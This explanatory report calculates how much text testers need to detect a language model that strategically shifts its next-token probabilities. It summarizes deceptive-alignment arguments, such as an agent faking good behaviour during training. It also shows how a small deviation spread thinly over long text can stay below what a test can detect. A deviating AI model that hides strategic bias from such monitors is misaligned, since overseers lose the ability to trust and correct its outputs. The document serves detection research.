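# Statistical power to detect small per-token deviations in a language model's predictions

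## What is a small deviation from honest prediction, and why look for one?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and developers train it by adjusting its parameters until it gives high probability to what people wrote. Some AI safety researchers worry that such a model could come to give certain continuations slightly too much or too little probability, always in the same direction, because of the effect the resulting answers would have on the world. The shift could be very small at each step. Whether a tester could detect it depends on how much text they examine, how precisely they can measure the model's probabilities, and how well they know what those probabilities should have been.

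### Tokens, loss and the entropy floor

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position, the model takes the preceding tokens (the context) and returns a next-token distribution, a list of probabilities that add up to one, with one probability for every token in its vocabulary. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model used in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025), has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. To write text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

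The same distribution can be used to score the model on existing text. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the penalty for that token is −log p. The penalty is zero if the model gave the token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave one half, and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. (These figures use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.) The loss is the average penalty over many tokens, and it is called the held-out loss when the text was not used in training. The held-out loss is the figure that matters, because a model can score well on its training text by memorizing it, without learning to predict new text. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran a large open model over 925 stories and obtained an average of 2.56 nats per token, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among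 13 equally likely tokens.

No amount of training brings the loss to zero on ordinary text, because ordinary text is not fully predictable. Many tokens could follow "She opened the", and different writers would choose differently. Suppose that someone knew the true probability of each. That person's average penalty would be the entropy of the text given its context. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the loss of any model as a sum:

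loss = entropy + KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's

The second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The entropy is therefore the lowest possible average loss, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies with the loss of the best possible predictor. On a short passage, a model's loss can fall below the entropy by chance.

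Nobody knows how high the floor is. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss of well-trained models keeps falling as the context grows, up to about 10,000 characters, and they saw no sign of a plateau on web text. Formulas that extrapolate from small models to large ones also give different floors. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), the widely used Chinchilla formula implies a floor well above zero for program code, while another formula, Farseer, puts it near zero. For recent web text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The top of that range is the lowest loss any model in their study achieved.

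### KL divergence and its units

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is the log of the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's, averaged over samples from the first.

If two outcomes each have a true probability of 50%, a model might give the first 51% and the second 49%. The log-ratio of the true probability to the model's is log(0.50/0.51), or −0.0198, when the first outcome occurs, and log(0.50/0.49), or +0.0202, when the second occurs. Each happens half the time, so the average is 0.0002 nats. The model's average loss is therefore 0.69335 nats, compared with 0.69315 for a perfect predictor.

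The two terms nearly cancel, so a small shift produces very little KL divergence. For small shifts, the divergence grows with the square of the shift. If the model had given the first outcome 60%, the error would have been ten times as large and the divergence a hundred times as large, at 0.02 nats. The divergence also depends on the starting probability. Moving a rare outcome from 1% to 2% produces about 0.003 nats, some fifteen times the divergence from the same one-point shift at 50%.

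For a language model, one computes the divergence in each context and averages over contexts to get a figure in nats per token. Different patterns of deviation can give the same average. A model that turned 50% into 51% at every token would average 0.0002 nats per token, and so would a model that turned 50% into 60% at one token in every 100 and didn't deviate at the others.

Published losses often come in bits per byte or bits per character, because models divide text into tokens differently, which makes their losses per token not comparable. Multiplying bits per byte by 0.693 and by the number of bytes per token gives nats per token. In the web text of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, 432,878 bytes made 92,160 tokens for one family of models, or 4.7 bytes per token, so one bit per byte equals about 3.3 nats per token. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) gives OLMo's limiting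 loss on a collection of web pages as both 2.40 nats per token and 0.72 bits per character. These two figures agree under the same conversion, using the 4.79 characters per token that Scheibner and colleagues report for OLMo 2 1B. A deviation of 0.0002 nats per token is about 0.00006 bits per byte, which is too small to show in a table of losses rounded to three decimal places.

### What "honest" means

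*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines honest as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". An honest predictor's outputs depend on its prior assumptions, its data and the kind of model it is, not on any preference about the effects of its answers. The definition explicitly allows an honest predictor to be wrong, for example because it has too little data, too little computing power or a bad prior.

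Bengio and colleagues have in mind a system that judges whether statements are true, but their definition extends fairly easily to next-token prediction. A model's honest prediction is the one it would give if it only estimated what comes next, without regard to the effects of its answer. A deviation is a systematic difference between the model's next-token distributions and its honest predictions.

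A tester can check calibration, the first part of the definition. Of the tokens to which a calibrated model gives a 70% probability, about 70% come next. But this is a weak test because, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, a model that ignored the context and always gave each token its overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated. By the same reasoning, a model that concealed what it knew about one subject, and used average frequencies there instead, could pass. The non-strategic part is harder to check because it concerns why the model gave a token a particular probability, which can't be determined from the probability alone.

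### Why a predictor might deviate

The cause usually proposed for such a deviation is an inner agent, a goal-directed process that has formed inside a model trained only to predict. The idea comes largely from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer in this sense, and it may produce a network that is also an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer. They warn against picturing a separate agent inside the network, because the network itself does the search.

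Training selects a network by its outputs, without any direct check on its objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training and lead to different behavior only later, when the doors are blue.

A more capable system might behave well in training so that it can pursue a different objective later. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent wants to reach corner B of a grid, but training rewards corner A. There are five rounds, and training can modify the agent only after the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. They call this deceptive alignment. It requires an objective that extends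 beyond the next training update, some understanding of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Their argument is theoretical. In 2019 they were certain that systems at the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and they wrote that it was very poorly understood when learning algorithms find mesa-optimizers.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) considers whether a model trained only to predict text could be deceptive. It lists what a language model might be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, and a deceptive agent seeking power. Hubinger and his colleagues regard prediction as the easiest case they know of for getting the intended objective. "Minimize the prediction error" is a simple goal to encode once a model understands the world, so a deceptive objective has little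 or no advantage in simplicity. Prediction also rewards each answer separately and does not directly encourage long-term planning. However, a good predictor of human text has to model people, who do plan, and training might put the machinery for modeling planning to another use. They add that a deceptive model has more leeway when users ask about situations that never occurred, because nobody can compare the answer with the facts.

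An inner agent that slightly distorted its predictions during training would be pursuing the training objective and its own at once, which Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call joint optimization. They think this state is unstable, because every increase in loss gives training something to correct. The network would end up either with the intended objective or predicting faithfully only for as long as that served its own objective. If they are right, a slight, steady deviation on ordinary text may be temporary, and a lasting one would occur on inputs that training does not cover. The correction could be slow, though, because a shift of 0.0002 nats gives training very little signal.

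If a model were exactly at the entropy floor, any deviation would raise its expected loss on the text in question, because its probabilities would already be the true ones. Real models are above the floor for ordinary reasons such as limited size and data. On the central estimate of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the best model they tested was about 0.016 nats per byte above it, or 0.08 nats per token at 4.7 bytes per token. That gap is nearly 400 times the deviation in the two-outcome example, though it could be anywhere from zero to about 0.35 nats per token over their range of floors. A tester who sees only the total gap cannot separate a small strategic part from the rest. Bengio and colleagues base their safety argument on the assumption that serious harm takes many coordinated deviations. They name as a remaining concern an inner optimizer that explains itself coherently while steering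 the outputs that matter for safety.

### What a tester can observe

A statistical test is a rule for when to reject a null hypothesis, the claim that nothing unusual is going on. Here the null hypothesis is that the model predicts honestly. The probability that the test reports a deviation when there is none is called its false-positive rate. The test can also miss a real deviation, and its power is the probability that it detects one.

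*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) discusses a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. Suppose we report a coin as biased if it lands heads at least 17 times. We would report a fair coin 0.13% of the time, which is the false-positive rate. We would report a coin that lands heads 85% of the time in 65% of trials, so the power against that coin is 65%. The power against a coin that lands heads 51% of the time is only 0.17%, barely above the false-positive rate. A lower threshold would detect the 51% coin more often, but it would flag the fair coin nearly as often. Distinguishing the two requires more tosses, which correspond to tokens in the case of a language model.

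A tester may have one or more of three things to work with:

- Loss on held-out text. The tester learns what probability the model gave to the tokens that people actually wrote, often only as an average over the whole text. The probabilities of all the other tokens stay out of sight.
- Sampled output. The tester sees text that the model has written, without probabilities, and this is commonly all that the user of a chat service gets. Each token is one toss of the coin. Since the model's own tokens become its later context, a deviation early in a passage can change everything after it.
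- The model's full next-token probabilities. The tester can choose any context and read off the whole distribution, about 100,000 numbers in the case of OLMo 2 1B.

A tester who sees only sampled output needs enough flips to distinguish the 51% coin's extra heads from chance variation. If the tester can see the full probabilities and knows that honest prediction is 0.50, a reading of 0.51 at the first token is enough to detect the deviation, within the precision of the arithmetic.

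For real text, though, nobody knows that the honest figure is 0.50, so a tester has to use a substitute. This might be an estimate of the entropy floor, a larger model, or a second model trained by the same recipe, though honest training runs also differ from one another. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used larger models in place of the true distribution to estimate how much of their smaller models' error showed up as disagreement between training runs, and the size of the estimate depended on which larger model they chose. If one reasonable substitute gives 0.52 and another gives 0.47, then measuring the model's figure as 0.51 to ten decimal places does not show whether the model has deviated. The number of tokens a tester needs therefore depends on the tester's kind of access and on the substitute for honest prediction.

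## How many tokens does the best possible test need?

The calculation is simplest for a tester who knows, in every context, both the honest distribution and the one a deviating model would use. The tester sees only text the model has written and has to decide which distribution produced it. No real tester knows this much, so the token counts for this case are minimums for anyone working from sampled output.

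### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared the trade-off between false positives and misses to a court's risk of convicting an innocent man or acquitting a guilty one. They left the investigator to judge which error is worse, since that depends on the consequences. They showed how to make one error as rare as possible once the investigator has set a limit on how often the other occurs.

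Any test of sampled text amounts to a list of the texts on which the tester will report a deviation. Each text has one probability under honest prediction and another under deviation. The honest probabilities of the listed texts add up to the false-positive rate, and their deviating probabilities add up to the power. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the list with the most power for a given false-positive rate. It contains the texts with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the probability under deviation divided by the probability under honesty:

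report a deviation if P(text | deviating) / P(text | honest) > k

The tester chooses the threshold k to give the false-positive rate they want.

The likelihood-ratio list has at least as much power as any rival list with the same false-positive rate. After we remove the texts that appear on both lists, the remaining texts on each list have the same total honest probability, c. Those left on the likelihood-ratio list all have ratios above k, so their total deviating probability is at least k × c. Those left on the rival list have ratios of k or less, so their total deviating probability is at most k × c.

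A test based on a worse statistic is less likely to detect a deviation from the same amount of data. One of Neyman and Pearson's examples uses five measurements from a normal population with a known mean to test whether the standard deviation is larger than supposed. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the best test misses a doubled standard deviation 42% of the time, while a test based on the ordinary sample variance, which ignores the known mean, misses it 49% of the time.

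### The log-likelihood ratio, token by token

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is therefore a sum with one term per token:

log-likelihood ratio = Σ log [ d(token | context) / h(token | context) ]

Here d is the deviating distribution and h is the honest one. A token adds to the total if it is more likely under d than under h, and subtracts from it if it is less likely.

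In the two-outcome example, with an honest probability of 50% and a deviating probability of 51%, the first outcome adds 0.0198 nats to the total and the second subtracts 0.0202. The average contribution is +0.0002 nats if the model is deviating and −0.0002 if it is honest. Each token moves the total up or down by about 0.02, so the noise in a single token is a hundred times the signal. More tokens help because the signal grows in proportion to the number of tokens, n, while the noise grows only with the square root of n.

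Every small deviation follows the same pattern. Write d = h(1 + u), where u is the proportional change in a token's probability. The average of u under h is zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. For small u, log(1 + u) is about u − u²/2. Averaging this under h gives minus half the mean of u², and averaging it under d gives plus half the mean of u². The variance is about the mean of u² in both cases. If e stands for the KL divergence per token, then each token contributes:

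- an average of about +e if the model is deviating;
- an average of about −e if the model is honest;
- a variance of about 2e either way.

The textbook *Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) describes the running total as a random walk that drifts up under one hypothesis and down under the other. In the 51% example, the total after 10,000 tokens is centered on +2 for a deviating model and on −2 for one that does not deviate, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases, so the two distributions still overlap a good deal.

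### The 3.1/e rule

After many tokens the total has roughly a normal distribution. The centers for the two hypotheses are 2ne apart and the standard deviation is √(2ne), so the distance between them is √(2ne) standard deviations. The threshold must be z_a standard deviations above the honest center to give the desired false-positive rate, and z_b below the deviating center to give the desired power. Both conditions hold once

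n = (z_a + z_b)² / (2e)

For a 5% false-positive rate z_a is 1.645, and for 80% power z_b is 0.842. That gives n ≈ 3.1/e.

In the 51% example, n is about 15,460 tokens. The best test counts how often the first outcome occurs and reports a deviation if the count is 7,832 or more. The count averages 7,730 for a model that doesn't deviate and 7,885 for one that does, with a standard deviation of 62 in both cases. The table gives the number of tokens for other deviations. Its last column is for Wald's test, which can stop early and is discussed below.

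| KL divergence per token (nats) | 5% false positives, 80% power | One-in-a-million false positives, 80% power | Average for Wald's test on a deviating model (5%, 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 310 | 1,600 | 190 |
| 0.001 | 3,100 | 16,000 | 1,900 |
| 0.0002 | 15,500 | 78,000 | 9,500 |
| 0.0001 | 31,000 | 160,000 | 19,000 |
| 0.00001 | 310,000 | 1.6 million | 190,000 |
| 0.000001 | 3.1 million | 16 million | 1.9 million |

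The best possible test can detect a deviation of 0.01 nats per token in about a page of text. Smaller shifts in probability take many more tokens to detect, because the divergence depends on the square of the shift. Changing 50% to 50.1% is a tenth of the shift in the 51% example, so the tester would need a hundred times as many tokens, about 1.5 million.

The rule is less exact when the deviation makes large proportional changes to the probabilities of rare tokens. If a token's probability goes from 1% to 2%, the KL divergence is 0.0039 nats in one direction (deviating relative to honest) and 0.0031 in the other. The rule gives 790 tokens with the first figure and 990 with the second, and the true requirement lies between them.

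### The cost of a stricter false-positive rate

A 5% false-positive rate is too high for many purposes, since a tester who checked 1,000 honest models would flag about 50 of them. At 80% power, lowering the rate to 1% raises the requirement from 3.1/e to 5.0/e tokens, and lowering it to 0.1% raises it to 7.7/e. A rate of one in a million requires 15.7/e. That is about five times as many tokens as the 5% rate requires, for a false-positive rate 50,000 times lower. Raising power from 80% to 99% while keeping the false-positive rate at 5% raises the requirement to 7.9/e.

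By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, a much lower false-positive rate requires relatively few extra tokens. If the tester fixes the chance of missing a deviation and uses the best test for each length of text, the false-positive rate falls roughly as exp(−ne) as the number of tokens n grows, so each additional 2.3/e tokens divides it by about ten. Polyanskiy and Wu derive the rule of thumb that the number of tokens needed is the logarithm of one over the false-positive rate, divided by e. They also prove that tolerating more misses does not make the rate fall any faster in the long run, even if the test misses 99.9% of deviations.

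The lemma describes very long texts and leaves out a term that grows with √n, so its rule of thumb usually underestimates the number of tokens needed. For a false positive rate of one in a million, it gives 13.8/e tokens, while the normal approximation at 80% power gives 15.7/e. In Polyanskiy and Wu's example, where one error rate is 0.1% and the other is 10⁻⁴⁰, the rule of thumb gives 92/e and the normal approximation gives about 134/e.

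### Wald's sequential test

A tester who fixes the number of tokens in advance will sometimes go on reading long after the answer is clear. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proposed checking the log-likelihood ratio after every observation. The test stops with a report of deviation when the total reaches an upper boundary, and with a verdict of honesty when it reaches a lower one. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the boundaries are approximately:

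- upper: log(0.80/0.05) = +2.77
- lower: log(0.20/0.95) = −1.56

If the model is deviating, the test ends with a total near +2.77 in 80% of cases and near −1.56 in the other 20%, so the average final total is 1.9 nats. The total rises by e per token on average, so the test takes about 1.9/e tokens on average, 38% fewer than the fixed-length test. If the model is not deviating, the same reasoning gives 1.3/e. Any single run may be much longer or shorter. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis.

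Wald's test saves more tokens over the fixed-length test as the error rates become stricter. With a false positive rate of one in a million and 80% power, it needs an average of 10.6/e tokens when the model deviates and 1.6/e when it doesn't, while the fixed-length test needs 15.7/e in both cases. If both error rates are one in a million, Wald's test needs an average of 13.8/e tokens and the fixed-length test needs 45/e.

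A tester can safely stop early only by using boundaries designed for early stopping. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare rerunning a fixed-length test on a growing dataset to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one looks significant. A tester who applied the ordinary 5% threshold after every token would flag any honest model eventually, because a random walk will at some point cross that threshold by chance.

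Gauthier and his colleagues monitor players in repeated games with a test built as a bet against the null hypothesis. The same idea works for tokens. A tester starts with one unit of money and multiplies it by d/h after each token. If the model is honest, the average multiplier is exactly one, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The tester can therefore look as often as they like and report a deviation at 20 units. If the deviation continues, the test always detects it eventually, after about 3.0/e tokens on average, but the test never clears an honest model.

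### Why dependent tokens can be added together

Unlike coin tosses, successive tokens are not independent. Summing their log-ratios still works because each ratio takes the context into account. The average log-ratios also add up, by the chain rule for KL divergence. The total divergence between two distributions over whole texts equals the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over the contexts that the deviating model produces.

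Suppose a model is writing a story in which the weather is either rain or sun. Honest prediction gives rain a 50% chance, and the deviating model gives it 51%. If both distributions continue a rainy story in the same way, and likewise a sunny one, then every later log-ratio is zero, even if the next 1,000 tokens of a rainy story are very different from those of a sunny one. The expected total is 0.0002 nats per story, regardless of length. The tester needs about 15,460 stories, and the roughly 15 million tokens that follow the weather choices provide no further evidence.

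The noise adds up in a similar way. The difference between each token's log-ratio and its expected value given the context averages zero whatever came before, so these differences are uncorrelated across positions and their variances add. The 3.1/e rule also requires the accumulated divergence to be about the same from one sample of text to the next. If the model deviates only when a certain subject comes up, a sample that never mentions the subject contains no evidence of the deviation.

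Polyanskiy and Wu extend the Chernoff–Stein lemma to dependent data from a stationary and ergodic source. Roughly, this means that the source's statistics do not change over time and that any one long sample is representative of the whole. The long-run divergence per token then replaces e. Gauthier and colleagues extend Wald's approach to games in which each round depends on the state left by earlier rounds. A model reading its own output is in the same situation.

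### Total KL divergence as the measure of evidence

In all these formulas, the number of tokens and the divergence per token appear only as a product, the total divergence K. A test on 310 tokens at 0.01 nats each therefore has the same power as one on 3.1 million tokens at 0.000001 nats each, because both total 3.1 nats. Under the normal approximation, the power at a 5% false-positive rate is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below √(2K) − 1.645. This is 99.8% when K is 10 nats, 41% when it is 1 nat, and 12% when it is 0.1 nats, compared with 5% for a test that flags models at random.

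A more general limit doesn't rely on the normal approximation. A test turns a text into a yes or a no, and Polyanskiy and Wu show that the divergence between the answers under the two hypotheses cannot exceed the divergence between the texts. If the answer is yes 80% of the time for deviating models and 5% of the time for honest ones, the divergence between the answers is

0.80 × log(0.80/0.05) + 0.20 × log(0.20/0.95) = 1.9 nats

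So no test can achieve those rates with a total below 1.9 nats, whatever the deviation is and however its evidence is spread over the text. Wald's test comes very close to this limit on average when e is small. By the same inequality, a total of 0.1 nats gives at most 17% power at a 5% false-positive rate.

A long text therefore doesn't guarantee detection. If a model deviates by 0.1 nats at the first token, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth at the third and so on, the total never exceeds 0.17 nats, even in an endless text. A process designed for a known length of text could also spread a fixed total evenly across it. Over a million two-way choices, a total of 0.1 nats is enough to raise the probability of one option in each choice from 50% to about 50.02%. Those options would be chosen about 224 more times than expected, but the standard deviation from chance alone is 500. Over 100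 million choices, they would be chosen about 2,240 more times, and the test's power would be 12% in both cases. The number of choices the process can change without raising the risk of detection grows with the square root of the text's length.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applies the same accounting to tests in which people choose between two models' answers. Lee proves that total KL divergence is necessary and sufficient for detection, up to constant factors. If people prefer one model 56% of the time, a two-sided test with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate needs about 731 judgments to detect the preference. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, Lee found that 17.6% of well-sampled pairs had preference rates within ten percentage points of 50%. Many such comparisons have too few votes for reliable detection, and Lee warns that an inconclusive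 result often reflects a small sample and does not show that the models are equal. The same caution applies when a test finds no deviation in a language model's output. After 1,000 tokens, a deviation of 0.0002 nats per token adds up to only 0.2 nats, and the best test would miss it about 84% of the time.

### One number for the power of the best test

Customers of a commercial language model usually can't tell whether the provider has changed it. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for ways to detect a change from the output alone. In their theoretical setup, a user sends the same prompt n times and records only the first token of each answer. The provider has moved the model's parameters in some direction by a distance s/√n, so the change gets smaller as the number of queries grows. As n increases, the miss rate of the best test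 approaches

P( Z ≤ z_a − s × SNR )

where Z is a standard normal variable. SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio. It is large when the change in parameters moves the token probabilities a lot compared with the random variation from sampling. The size of the vocabulary, the number of parameters and the details of the network matter only through this one number.

This theorem agrees with the 3.1/e rule. For a small change, (s × SNR)² equals twice the total KL divergence over the n queries, so the theorem gives the same power as the formula above. If the change shrinks as 1/√n, that total stays constant, so the power settles at an intermediate value instead of approaching 100%. Chauvin and his colleagues prove the result only for independent first tokens, because dependence between successive tokens makes their analysis much harder.

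Their theorem also shows how much choosing the prompt can help, since the same change in parameters can have a high signal-to-noise ratio on one prompt and a low one on another. Suppose a model changes a probability of 50% to 60% at one token in every 100 and leaves the rest unchanged. A tester who reads ordinary text needs about 15,000 tokens to detect this, but one who knows which contexts are affected and can request them directly needs only about 154 samples. Lee's results on human judgments are similar. Concentrating on certain kinds of prompt helps if they carry most of the signal, but no allocation helps much if all kinds carry about the same amount. Chauvin and colleagues look for especially sensitive prompts, called border inputs, where the two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities.

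## Can held-out loss reveal the deviation?

A tester who cannot compute the likelihood ratio may still be able to measure the model's held-out loss. If honest prediction matched the true probabilities, a deviation with a KL divergence of e would raise the expected loss by exactly e nats per token. The tester could then run the model on a large amount of text and check whether its loss was e too high.

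### The noise in an average loss

Some tokens are easy to predict and others are nearly impossible, so the penalty varies widely between tokens, with standard deviation s. If the n tokens in a sample were independent, the average loss would have a standard error of s/√n. The standard error is roughly how far the average on one sample tends to fall from the average over all text of the same kind.

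We can work out s for a real model from published figures. llama.cpp is a program for running language models on ordinary computers, and its documentation, *Perplexity*, gives the perplexity of many models with error bars. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a 1% error in perplexity is an error of 0.01 nats in the loss. For an 8-bit copy of Llama 2 7B, the perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles is 5.799 ± 0.032. The loss is therefore 1.758 nats, with a standard error of 0.0056. The source code of llama.cpp's *perplexity* tool shows that it cuts the text into chunks of 512 tokens and scores 255 tokens in the second half of each. A run posted in a discussion of a code change by ikawrakow (2023) covered 655 chunks, or about 167,000 scored tokens. Multiplying 0.0056 by the square root of 167,000 gives s ≈ 2.3 nats.

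Suppose the tester knows exactly what loss an honest model would have. To detect a rise of D with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, they need a standard error about 2.5 times smaller than D, so

n ≈ 6.2 s² / D²

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a formula of the same form for benchmark questions, with a somewhat larger constant because it covers differences in either direction. With the one-sided formula, detecting a rise of 0.001 nats takes about 33 million tokens when s = 2.3, and about 39 million on more varied text with s = 2.5. The best possible test needs only 3,100 tokens by the 3.1/e rule.

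| Deviation (nats per token) | Tokens needed using loss, s = 2.3 | Tokens needed by the best possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 330,000 | 310 |
| 0.001 | 33 million | 3,100 |
| 0.0002 | 820 million | 15,500 |
| 0.0001 | 3.3 billion | 31,000 |
| 0.00001 | 330 billion | 310,000 |

Halving the deviation doubles the number of tokens needed for the best test but quadruples the number needed for a test based on average loss. This is because the noise per token in the best test shrinks with the deviation, to 0.045 nats when e is 0.001, while the noise per token in the loss stays at 2.3 nats.

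These token counts are large but sometimes feasible. The run in ikawrakow's discussion took about seven minutes on a desktop computer. At that speed, scoring 33 million tokens would take about a day, and scoring 3.3 billion would take over three months. The usual test, which has 167,000 tokens, can reliably detect only rises in loss of about 0.014 nats or more.

Much of the noise comes from a small number of tokens with very high penalties. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) measured the penalties of a 34-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. The mean was 1.44 nats and the median was 0.61, but 5% of tokens had penalties above 5.57 nats.

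Honest prediction does not minimize the median penalty, so the median is a poor substitute for the mean as a way to reduce noise. If one outcome has a true probability of 60%, an honest forecast has a median penalty of 0.51 nats. A forecast of 99% has a median penalty of 0.01, although its mean is far worse. Guo and colleagues found the same effect in a real model. They trained a second model of the same size to imitate only the first model's five most likely tokens in each context. Its median penalty fell to 0.53 while its mean rose to 1.71. A model that systematically gives unlikely tokens too little probability can therefore score better on the median than an honest one.

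### Tokens from the same document

The formula above treats tokens as independent, but tokens from the same document are not. Some documents, such as a legal notice, may be predictable throughout, while others, such as a poem, may be hard to predict throughout. After scoring one page of a document, a tester therefore learns less about the model's overall loss from the next page than from a page of a different document.

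Even a weak correlation matters when documents are long. If each document has m tokens and any two penalties in the same document have correlation r, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what the simple formula gives. With 1,000 tokens per document and a correlation of 0.01, this factor is about 11, so the tester would need about 360 million tokens instead of 33 million.

A clustered standard error estimates this effect from the data, without assuming a value for r:

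clustered standard error = (1/n) × √[ Σ over documents ( Σ over tokens (penalty − average) )² ]

To compute a standard error clustered by document, the tester subtracts the overall average from each penalty, adds up the differences within each document, and squares each total. In a document that is harder than average, the differences tend to have the same sign, so the squared total is large. If penalties within documents are uncorrelated, the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one.

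Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on benchmarks with groups of related questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on mathematics questions translated into several languages and 1.10 on school reading tests. When the standard error is three times as large, a tester needs nine times as much data for the same precision.

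Many published error bars ignore such effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. llama.cpp also computes its errors as if tokens were independent, so the true uncertainty in the Llama 2 loss is probably more than 0.0056 nats. This does not affect the estimate of s = 2.3, because that estimate comes from reversing the same calculation.

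Clustered standard errors are reliable only with enough documents. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals, including clustered ones, can fail with fewer than a few hundred data points. In a loss measurement, each document counts as roughly one data point, so a few dozen long articles may be too few even if they contain several hundred thousand tokens. A tester gets a more precise average from the same number of tokens by taking short extracts from many documents.

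### Scoring two models on the same text

Most of the noise disappears when a tester scores two models on the same text and subtracts one penalty from the other at each token. A token that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so the difficulty cancels. If both models' penalties have standard deviation s and their correlation is r, the variance of the difference is

2s² (1 − r)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that, on ordinary benchmarks, this kind of pairing can reveal differences several times smaller at the same power. Pairing helps far more when the two models are nearly identical, such as a model and its quantized copy, which stores the parameters with less precision (for example, 8 bits each instead of 16) to save memory. The copy's predictions differ slightly from the original's, much as a deviating model's predictions would differ from honest ones,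 and in this case the tester has the original for comparison.

llama.cpp reports three measurements for copies of Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives them in nats per token, with perplexities converted to losses. The original's loss is 1.830 ± 0.006.

| Copy | Loss | Change in loss, paired by token | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.830 ± 0.006 | 0.0004 ± 0.0002 | 0.001355 ± 0.000006 |
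| 6-bit | 1.833 ± 0.006 | 0.0035 ± 0.0003 | 0.00545 ± 0.00004 |
| 4-bit | 1.857 ± 0.006 | 0.0278 ± 0.0007 | 0.0313 ± 0.0002 |
| 2-bit | 2.277 ± 0.006 | 0.448 ± 0.003 | 0.445 ± 0.002 |

A tester who compared only the losses could not distinguish the 8-bit or 6-bit copy from the original. For the 8-bit copy, pairing makes the error 38 times smaller. Achieving the same reduction without pairing would take about 1,400 times as much text.

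Pairing works so well because the difference between two penalties is a log-likelihood ratio, log(h/d), with the original as h and the copy as d. The noise in this difference should therefore be about √(2e) per token, as in the best possible test. The 4-bit copy of Llama 2 7B has a KL divergence of 0.0127 nats, so the noise should be about 0.16 nats per token, and its published error bar implies 0.17.

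A tester who has both models' full next-token probabilities can measure the KL divergence directly. This averages over every token in the vocabulary at each position, which removes the noise from which token happened to come next. The divergence still varies between positions, but for the 8-bit copy the error falls by another factor of 27, to 0.000006 nats.

The figure is not that accurate, however, because llama.cpp rounds the original's probabilities to save space when storing them. When it compared the original with its own stored probabilities, the KL divergence came out at 0.00055 nats instead of zero. That error is about 40% of the figure for the 8-bit copy. Storing more digits would reduce it, but using more text would not. With this rounding, it would be hard to measure the 0.0002 nats of the two-outcome example.

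Pairing also helps with separately trained models. In *GatedV*, Yu and Zhou (2026) compared a standard network with a slightly modified one, each with 26 million parameters. They trained three pairs, and the two models in each pair started from the same weights and trained on the same text. They scored one 256-token extract from each of 2,048 documents and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole documents, which allows for correlation within them. The modified network's loss was 0.0243 nats lower, with a 95% interval from 0.0232 to 0.0255. This implies a standard error of about 0.0006 nats from roughly half a million tokens. The interval treats the trained models as fixed, so it excludes variation between training runs.

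### Why a deviation can lower the loss

The 6-bit copy of Llama 3 8B has a KL divergence of 0.0055 nats from the original, but its loss is only 0.0035 nats higher. Rounding in the stored probabilities explains only a small part of the gap. The original also has errors, and some of the copy's changes happen to correct them. If the original were a perfect predictor, the two figures would agree apart from noise.

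Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 60%, but the honest model gives it 50% because it has too little data. A deviation to 51% moves the model closer to the truth and lowers the expected loss by 0.0038 nats, while a deviation to 49% raises the loss by 0.0042 nats. Both deviations have a KL divergence of only 0.0002 nats from the honest prediction, so the loss can rise or fall by about twenty times the divergence.

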